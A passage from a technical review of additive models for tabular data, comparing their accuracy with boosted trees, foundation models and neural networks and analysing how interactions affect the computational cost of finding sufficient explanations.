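| Treasury rates | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.904 | −0.275 |
| Laptop prices | 0.666 | 0.646 | −0.012 | −2.356 |
| Computer activity (left out of the average) | 0.977 | 0.979 | −231.8 | −5.5 |

The last row is a more serious problem. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out datasets on which both models had an R² below zero in the removed region, reasoning that both had failed. On two of these datasets, both about computer activity, the GA2M did far worse than LightGBM, and including them would reverse the average. This is probably because a smooth function can swing to extreme values where it has no data, while a tree's predictions stay close to outcomes in the training data. The GA2M usually predicted unfamiliar cases better than LightGBM, but its worst failures were much worse.

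### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Boosted trees are no longer always the strongest competitor, because pretrained networks called tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, now often beat them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. *TabTune* (2025), which describes a software library for these models, reports average accuracies of 0.85 to 0.88 for foundation models and 0.83 to 0.86 for boosted trees. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default, and on six of seven for predicting how much lenders lose when they do.

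Boosted trees still score higher than TabPFN-3 on some datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 on the MIMIC intensive-care records and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792. The gap was similar on eICU, another set of intensive-care records. TabPFN-3 scored higher on smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease.

These figures compare foundation models with boosted trees, so they show the gap for additive models only indirectly. A good GA2M roughly matches boosted trees on a typical table, and foundation models are two or three percentage points ahead of the trees. A GA2M therefore probably trails the best black boxes by two or three points on a typical classification table. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons use different datasets.

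Some benchmarks also restrict the additive model more than a user would. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) covers 55 datasets and includes an explainable boosting machine, but switches off its interactions to save computing time. The paper acknowledges that this may understate the model's accuracy.

### Predicting the loss from the variance at each order

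How much a low-order model loses depends on how much of the outcome's variation comes from higher-order interactions. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu set out the exact relationship for independent covariates. The functional ANOVA decomposition divides a function $F$ into components $f_S$ that are then uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \sum_{S} V_S, \qquad V_S = \operatorname{Var}\big(f_S(x_S)\big).$$

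If a model includes only the components in a collection $\mathcal{I}$, the lowest squared error it can reach is the total variance of the components it leaves out:

$$\min \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(F(x) - \sum_{S \in \mathcal{I}} g_S(x_S)\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{S \notin \mathcal{I}} V_S.$$

This table shows how much the shares can differ between simple rules. In each row, the covariates are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

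| Condition | Variance at order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two covariates are 1 | 67% | 33% | – |
| Exactly one of two covariates is 1 | 0% | 100% | – |
| All of three covariates are 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| An odd number of three covariates are 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A GA2M would miss only 14% of the variance in the third row, even though the rule involves three covariates, but it would miss all of it in the fourth. Low-order models can therefore do well on data with high-order interactions, as long as the effects don't cancel at lower orders. Risks that require several conditions at once resemble the third row, which may be one reason pairwise interactions are so often enough.

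Correlation between covariates changes how much accuracy a first-order model gives up. In the earlier example, both covariates are 1 with probability 0.4 and both are 0 with probability 0.4, so they usually agree. With these probabilities, the best first-order model for the first row predicts −0.1 if neither covariate is 1, 0.4 if one is and 0.9 if both are. Its squared error is 0.04, or 17% of the variance, compared with 33% for independent covariates. The loss is smaller because the interaction is partly redundant when the covariates are correlated.

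The formula also fails when covariates are correlated. The usual replacement for $V_S$, the covariance between a component and the whole function, was −0.08 for this interaction under conditional averages, and a squared error cannot be negative. Enouen and Liu know of no measure that gives the loss directly in this case, so an analyst has to fit models of different orders and compare them.

### InstaSHAP and its results on tables

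Enouen and Liu developed InstaSHAP to train an additive model that also gives Shapley values immediately. During training, the program hides a random set of covariates in each case. A component contributes only if all its covariates are visible, and the sum has to match the average prediction given the visible ones. The age curve therefore has to predict as well as it can without help from any heat map. This produces the division by conditional averages, with no separate purification step. The Shapley value of covariate $i$ is then

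$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|},$$

which means that the covariates in an interaction share it equally. In the first row of the table above, when both covariates are 1, each has a single effect of 1/4 and receives half of an interaction of 1/4, for a total of 3/8. Someone who sees only the 3/8 can't tell that a third of it comes from the interaction.

For this reason, Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether a first-order model can match a black box before trusting the black box's Shapley values. The first-order model failed to match it on both of the real datasets they tried. On bike rentals, it left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for an ordinary neural network and 6.2% for a model with 20 groups of up to three covariates. On data about which kind of tree covers a plot of land, the first-order model was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 80.4%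 for the network and 82.2% for an additive model with 50 groups of up to five covariates.

These additive models beat the networks, which supports the view that models of tabular data rarely need very high-order interactions. But the tree-cover model may include interactions of five covariates, which even the experienced readers in Halford's experiment could not follow, so we can't infer from its accuracy how well a model with only curves and heat maps would do.

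### Measuring additivity in an ordinary network

Di Cecco approached the question from the other side, starting with an unrestricted network and penalizing its interactions during training. The penalty, called the quadrilateral loss, swaps one covariate between two cases. Let $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ be two patients. Write $x^{(i)}$ for the first patient with the second patient's value of covariate $i$, and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ for the second patient with the first patient's value. Then

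$$Q_i = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) + f(\tilde{x}).$$

In the example of two drugs with an interaction of 3, the first patient might take both drugs and the second neither. Then $Q_i$ is $5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3$, the same difference that SIAN's score squares. In a first-order model, the swap only moves a contribution from one patient to the other, so $Q_i$ is always zero. Di Cecco also proved the converse, that if $Q_i$ is zero for every covariate and every possible pair of cases, the function is a sum of curves.

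Training minimizes the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the average of $Q_i^2$. Calculating each $Q_i$ takes only four predictions. $Q_i$ also works for piecewise linear networks, where the mixed second derivative, the more obvious test for interactions, is zero almost everywhere no matter how strong the interactions are.

On California house prices, a small penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of the interaction in the network was therefore unnecessary. Removing nearly all of the rest raised the error more, to 0.470 at the largest penalty.

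Di Cecco then compared larger networks with several exactly additive models on six datasets. The figures are squared errors, so lower is better. The last column shows the best additive model's error on each dataset.

| Data | Rows | Ordinary network | Network with penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | Best first-order model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 20,433 | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.338 |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 4.74 | 4.40 | 4.41 |
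| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.412 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 64.2 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
| Daily bike rentals | 728 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.399 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 9.90 | 10.65 | 12.13 |

A first-order model beat the ordinary network on three of the six datasets. Di Cecco attributes this to the small size of those datasets, on which an unrestricted network can learn interactions that are only noise. The additive form prevents this. On the much larger California dataset, Di Cecco says additivity raises error by about 35%. That is true of the neural additive models, but the best first-order model in the table, made of boosted one-split trees, had an error 20% higher than the network's.

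The result on the concrete data is less favorable to first-order models than it looks. The first-order model's error of 32.3 corresponds to an R² of about 0.88, and the ordinary network's error to 0.77. On the same data, though with a different split, the GA2M of Dimitriadis and colleagues reached 0.93 and LightGBM 0.91. The ordinary network was a weak baseline, and interactions probably do matter for concrete.

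Three small medical datasets, with 303 to 768 patients each, gave similar results. For heart disease, the additive models had AUCs between 0.905 and 0.926, compared with 0.895 for the ordinary network. Di Cecco writes that every additive method beat the network on all three datasets, but the one-split trees did slightly worse than the network at predicting the progression of diabetes.

The penalty also showed that a network does not always need its strong interactions. On the California data, the interactions of latitude and longitude were the largest before the penalty took effect, then shrank more than a thousandfold. Average occupancy had the smallest interactions at first and the largest at the end. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between covariates' interaction strengths before and after the penalty averaged 0.25. Methods that choose pairs by their strength in an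 unrestricted network, as SIAN does, may therefore keep some that a restricted model does not need.

A penalized network has small interactions of every order, so no set of plots can show a reader exactly what it computes. Di Cecco argues that it can still be easier to understand than an exactly additive model, whose curves may become very jagged to compensate for missing interactions. Nobody tested this with readers, and an interaction that is small on average can still be large for some patients.

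### Photographs and text

The results so far come from tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. A pixel has no fixed meaning, since it can show a wing in one photograph and the sky in another. Enouen and Liu tested additive models on photographs of birds, each divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The first-order model adds up one contribution per patch. The fourth-order and ninth-order models add up contributions from blocks of 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 patches.

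| Task | Single patches | 2 × 2 blocks | 3 × 3 blocks | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species | 33.2% | 45.8% | 46.8% | 65.0% |
| 37 families | 53.7% | 66.3% | 66.8% | 81.8% |

Even at order nine, the additive model was 18 percentage points less accurate on species and 15 on families. Going from four patches to nine barely improved accuracy, so the missing interactions may be between distant parts of the picture, or among many more patches. Enouen and Liu also say that a better-designed additive model might close some of the gap.

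The first-order model is also less readable than its order suggests. Each patch contains 256 pixels, so its contribution is a function of hundreds of numbers, too many to plot as a curve. A model with one curve per pixel would be readable in principle, but it would have even less information to work with. Enouen and Liu say that the gap is very large for language as well, although they ran no experiments on text. In the phrase "not bad", for example, the contribution of each word depends on the other.

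## How interactions affect the cost of computing an explanation

Experiments with readers are slow, but researchers can test interpretability without readers. They choose a question someone might ask about a prediction and work out how much computation it takes to answer.

A sufficient explanation is a set of covariates whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other covariates take within a stated range. The full set is always sufficient, so the useful task is to find the smallest sufficient set.

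### Finding the smallest explanation by hand

Suppose a first-order model predicts readmission when the score is 0 or more. For one patient, the constant of −2.0 and four contributions add up to a score of 2.0. The last column shows how far each covariate could lower the score if its value changed.

| Covariate | Contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
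| Earlier admissions | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Blood pressure | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Heart rate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The prediction cannot change as long as the covariates that are free to vary can lower the score by no more than 2.0 in total. To free as many as possible, we start with the covariates that can lower it least. Heart rate, blood pressure and earlier admissions can lower the score by 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.8, so all three can vary, and age alone is a sufficient explanation.

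A greedy search goes through the covariates in some order and frees each one if the prediction stays safe. If it starts with age, it uses up 1.8 of the available 2.0 and can't free anything else. Its explanation then consists of the other three covariates. All three are necessary once age is free, but the explanation is three times as long as the smallest one.

Sorting works here because the drop for each covariate doesn't depend on the others. Interactions take this property away.

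### NP-hardness and a harder class

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the problem. A method takes polynomial time if this time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. Trying every set of covariates takes longer than polynomial time, because each additional covariate doubles the number of sets.

The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. For example, a completed sudoku is quick to check even if it was slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The class coNP is defined in the same way as NP, but for "no" answers. One example is whether a given set of covariates is sufficient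 to determine the prediction, because a single combination of values of the other covariates that changes the prediction proves that it isn't.

Finding the smallest sufficient explanation for an ordinary neural network is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ (Sigma-2-P) includes problems for which even a proposed "yes" answer is hard to check. A typical question is whether *there is* a set of five covariates such that, *for all* values of the others, the prediction stays the same. Checking a proposed set means showing that no combination of the other values changes the prediction. Under standard assumptions, a $\Sigma_2^P$-hard problem can't be solved with a polynomial number of uses of a machine that solves any NP problem in one step.

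### First-order models are not always easy

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines mathematically whether a GAM is easy to explain because its curves are separate, as people often assume. For the several kinds of explanation it covers, the paper finds that this depends on the type of component, the values that the covariates can take and the question asked. In this table of its results, "complete" means that a problem belongs to a complexity class and is as hard as any problem in it.

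| Question | Short list of values per covariate, any component | Continuous covariates, splines | Continuous covariates, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient explanation | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Smallest set of covariates whose change could flip the prediction | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Whether a covariate never affects the predicted class | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
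| Shapley value, model that predicts a number | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Shapley value, model that predicts a class | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The difficult step in computing a sufficient explanation is finding the lowest point of each curve. A cubic spline reaches its lowest point either at the end of a piece or where the slope is zero, so a program can compute it directly and then sort the drops as in the example. If a covariate has few possible values, such as ages in whole years, the program can try them all, even when the component is a neural network.

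Computing an explanation can be much harder for a network with one continuous input. Bassan and colleagues prove this by building a network whose first layers extract the binary digits of the input and whose later layers use those digits as answers to a logic puzzle. An input with 50 binary digits then stands for 50 yes-or-no answers, and finding the lowest point of the network's output curve would solve the puzzle. Such a curve has a huge number of narrow dips, far more than a doctor is likely to see in an age curve. Rounding each covariate to a short list of values removes the difficulty, and many programs for fitting GAMs already do this.

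The paper gives the same hardness result for boosted trees, but this seems to be a mistake. When every tree uses the same single covariate, their sum changes only at their cut points. A program can find the lowest sum by evaluating the trees once between each pair of neighboring cuts, which takes polynomial time. Explainable boosting machines with one function per covariate should therefore be as easy as splines.

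The last two rows of the table show how much the cost depends on the question. If a model predicts a number and its covariates are independent, the Shapley value of age is age's centered contribution, which a reader can take from the age curve. If the model predicts a class, computing the Shapley value means counting the combinations of values on each side of the cutoff. Counting problems of this kind fall in the complexity class #P, and computer scientists believe they are even harder than the problems in $\Sigma_2^P$.

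### Neural additive models need few queries

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) showed that NAMs are still far easier to explain than ordinary networks. The method uses a verifier, a program that either proves that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a range or finds an input that breaks the limit. Each query to the verifier is an NP-hard problem, but verifiers handle small networks well. In practice, the running time depends on how many queries the search for an explanation needs and how large the networks are.

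The search has three steps:

1. For each covariate, ask the verifier whether the subnetwork's output ever falls below a certain value. Each answer halves the interval that contains the lowest point.
2. Stop when the intervals for different covariates no longer overlap, and sort the covariates by their largest drop.
3. Find the longest run of small drops that leaves the prediction safe, by repeatedly halving the sorted list. With 30 covariates, this takes about five queries to the whole model.

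The first step can run on all the subnetworks at once. In the worst case, the total number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the model's description, whereas for an ordinary network it can grow exponentially with the number of covariates.

On breast cancer data, the new explanations averaged 4.0 covariates and took 36 seconds each to find. A greedy search that freed covariates in a fixed order produced explanations that averaged 16.6 covariates and took 635 seconds each. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, the new explanations averaged 5.6 covariates, compared with 15.6 for the greedy search, but took about twice as long to find.

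Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, much as a program samples a subnetwork to draw its curve. On HELOC this took seven seconds and gave explanations of only 3.0 covariates, but the verifier confirmed just 25% of them. It confirmed 31% on a second credit dataset. Bassan and colleagues blame peaks and dips between the samples. Another possible cause is that 1,000 combinations of values rarely include the worst value of every free covariate at once. Looking up the lowest point of each curve separately would avoid that second problem but could still miss a narrow dip.

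### Interactions make the problem hard again

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, by Idan Refaeli and colleagues, extends this work to any-order NAMs, in which a subnetwork can take any number of covariates. Their main theorem is that at some constant order, which they don't specify, finding the smallest sufficient explanation becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as hard as it is for an ordinary neural network.

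The published proof has a gap because it limits every condition in a logical formula to a constant number of variables but also requires one condition to contain all the variables. The model would then have only a constant number of covariates, which makes the problem easy. The theorem is still true and can be proved with a different construction.

Consider a game in which one player sets some switches and a second player then sets the others. The first player wins if at least one condition on a list holds, and each condition involves at most three switches. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a standard $\Sigma_2^P$-hard problem. An additive model with yes-or-no covariates can imitate the game:

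- Each of the first player's switches becomes two covariates, one for "on" and one for "off". Each of the second player's switches becomes one covariate.
- Each condition becomes a component function that adds 1 to the score if the condition holds.
- Each on–off pair has a component that subtracts a very large number if both covariates are 0.
- The constant is −1/2, so the score is positive if some condition holds and no penalty applies.

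Suppose the first player has 20 switches, and in the case being explained every "on" and "off" covariate is 1 and at least one condition holds. To avoid the penalty, an explanation of 20 covariates has to fix exactly one covariate in each on–off pair, which amounts to setting the switches. All the other covariates can vary, so the explanation is sufficient exactly when the first player has won.

No component in this model takes more than three covariates. Pairs are enough too, because for covariates equal to 0 or 1,

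$$xyz = \min_{w \in \{0,1\}} \big[\,xy + xz + yz + w(1 - x - y - z)\,\big].$$

This replaces a function of three covariates with functions of pairs and one extra covariate $w$. A sufficient explanation must already hold at the lowest possible score, so taking the minimum over $w$ doesn't change whether an explanation is sufficient. Therefore, in the worst case, a GA2M is as hard to explain in this sense as an unrestricted network.

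### Strongly sufficient explanations

The difficulty comes from components that share covariates. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate this with three binary covariates. One component, $f_{12}$, depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and another, $f_{23}$, depends on $x_2$ and $x_3$. The case to explain has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, and the proposed explanation fixes $x_1$ and $x_3$, so only $x_2$ can vary.

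| Value of $x_2$ | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both components | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in both components | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in $f_{12}$ and 1 in $f_{23}$ | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The score is positive for both possible values of $x_2$, so the explanation is sufficient. A program that minimized each component separately would get −4, which no input can produce.

Refaeli and colleagues call an explanation strongly sufficient if it passes this stricter test, in which each component can use its own value for a shared covariate. Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient, but the example shows that a sufficient explanation may not be strongly sufficient.

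The stricter test restores the method of adding up drops. Let $\Delta_T(U)$ be the largest drop in component $T$ when the covariates in $U$ are free, and let $U_T$ be the free covariates that belong to $T$. An explanation is strongly sufficient exactly when

$$\sum_{T} \Delta_T(U_T) \le |F(x)|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the score. A function of one covariate has one drop to calculate. A function of two has three, because either covariate can be free or both can, and a function of three has seven. Sorting no longer works, so an optimization program searches for the smallest set. It solves the problem once with the verifier's lower bounds on the drops and once with the upper bounds. If both give the same number of covariates, the search is over. Otherwise the verifier narrows the bounds and the program tries again. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the size of the model.

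Strongly sufficient explanations can be longer than necessary. On two datasets small enough for an exhaustive search, they averaged 1.57 and 0.82 covariates, while the smallest sufficient explanations averaged 1.26 and 0.62. For one patient whom a model classified as free of heart disease, the method of Refaeli and colleagues returned five covariates, including the type of chest pain and whether exercise caused angina. A greedy search returned eight. Their method rules out only strongly sufficient explanations with four or fewer covariates, although they write that no explanation that short exists for this patient.

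### Overlapping pairs

The second way to make the problem manageable is to limit how components overlap. Refaeli and colleagues draw a graph in which each covariate is a point and a line joins any two that appear in the same component. They then group the covariates that are connected, directly or through others.

Suppose a model has functions of the pairs {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. Covariates 1 and 4 never appear together, but covariates 2 and 3 connect them, so all four form one group. A second model has functions of the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, which form three groups of two. Both models have three heat maps and are of order two. The program has to consider 15 sets of free covariates for the group of four, but only three for each group of two, or nine in all.

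If the program treats each group as a single component, the strict test and the ordinary test agree, because different groups share no covariates. The method then finds the smallest sufficient explanation for the original model. This is practical only if the groups are small. In a model with 30 covariates and functions of all the pairs, all 30 covariates fall into a single group, which has more than a billion sets of free covariates. A chain of 29 pairs (the first covariate with the second, the second with the third, and so on) also puts all 30 in one group, even though a reader would have only 29 heat maps to look at.

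Groups of interacting covariates can be small even when no limit is set in advance. When Refaeli and colleagues used SIAN's selection procedure on two medical datasets, the largest groups had only three or four covariates. The resulting models were about three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks that guided the selection.

### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on models of order two, letting continuous covariates vary by a tenth of a standard deviation. Some models were sparse, with small groups, and the others included every pair. The table shows the average explanation length as a percentage of all the covariates.

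| Data | Smallest explanation, sparse model | Greedy search, sparse model | Strongly sufficient, all pairs | Greedy search, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 19.5 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 45.2 |
| Bike rentals | 23.5 | 29.1 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Breast cancer | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| California house prices | 15.7 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Reoffending | 19.7 | 31.5 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Diabetes | 8.8 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
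| German credit | 31.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 77.7 |
| Heart disease | 18.9 | 24.5 | 29.1 | 27.1 |
| HELOC | 21.1 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 72.0 |

The difference in explanation size is largest on HELOC, a credit dataset with 22 covariates here. The smallest explanation of the sparse model used 21.1% of the covariates on average, or between four and five, while explanations from greedy search used 55.2%, or about 12. Greedy search took an average of 50 minutes per case, close to the one-hour limit mentioned elsewhere in the paper, so unfinished searches may account for part of the difference.

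For models that include every pairwise interaction, strongly sufficient explanations were shorter than those from both versions of greedy search on only four of the nine datasets. But they were usually much faster to compute, taking an average of 63 seconds on the income data compared with 37 minutes for greedy search.

Many of these explanations are short because the covariates could vary only a little. An average below one covariate means that some predictions needed no fixed covariates. When continuous covariates could take any value in the range of the training data, strongly sufficient explanations for heart disease grew from 29% to 61% of the covariates, or from about four to eight.

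Interactions made explanations slower to compute, even when they did not improve accuracy. On the heart disease data, the first-order and second-order models were all 85.25% accurate. An explanation took about one second for the first-order model, 131 seconds for the model with all pairs and 183 seconds for the sparse one.

Higher orders increased the cost further, as the sparse models of the bike rentals show:

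| Order | Largest group allowed | Accuracy | Average explanation (covariates) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.9163 | 2.82 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 5 | 0.9180 | 2.90 | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9295 | 3.37 | 58 minutes |

At order four, the method found a usable explanation within an hour for only 1,096 of 3,450 cases (31.8%). The average of 3.37 covariates is based only on those cases, which were probably the easier ones. The larger groups at higher orders may explain some of the extra time.

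### What hardness means for a person reading plots

A hardness result describes how difficult the worst models of a given type become as they grow larger. A particular fitted model may still be easy, and the verifier handled most of the second-order models above in minutes. The result is most useful as a warning that no method will be fast for all models with interactions.

Difficulty for a computer is also a poor measure of difficulty for a person. Explanations of a spline model with 10,000 curves are easy to compute, but nobody could read the model. A computer can quickly check a component of five yes-or-no covariates, but the readers in Halford's experiment could not follow one. These three papers also do not test whether shorter sufficient explanations help people understand a prediction.

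Many everyday tasks, such as computing one prediction or finding the effect of a change in age, don't require searching through sets of covariates.

Computational hardness matters more to a reader who wants a guarantee. Suppose that several of a patient's test results are missing and a doctor wants to know whether the model would predict high risk whatever the results were. In a first-order model, the doctor can find the lowest possible score by adding the lowest points of the missing covariates' curves to the rest of the score. With heat maps that share covariates, the lowest cell in one map may require high blood pressure and the lowest cell in another may require low blood pressure, so adding the lowest cells can give a score lower than any the patient could have.

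The doctor can still check for strong sufficiency by hand by adding up the lowest cells. If the total stays above the cutoff, the prediction holds. If it falls below, the doctor has to search for a single set of test results that would lower the score that far, which can become impractical with many overlapping maps. Even if the doctor finds one, it may describe a patient who could not exist, because the definition allows impossible combinations, such as a 60-year-old born in 2010. When covariates are closely related, an explanation may therefore include some only to rule out such impossible patients.
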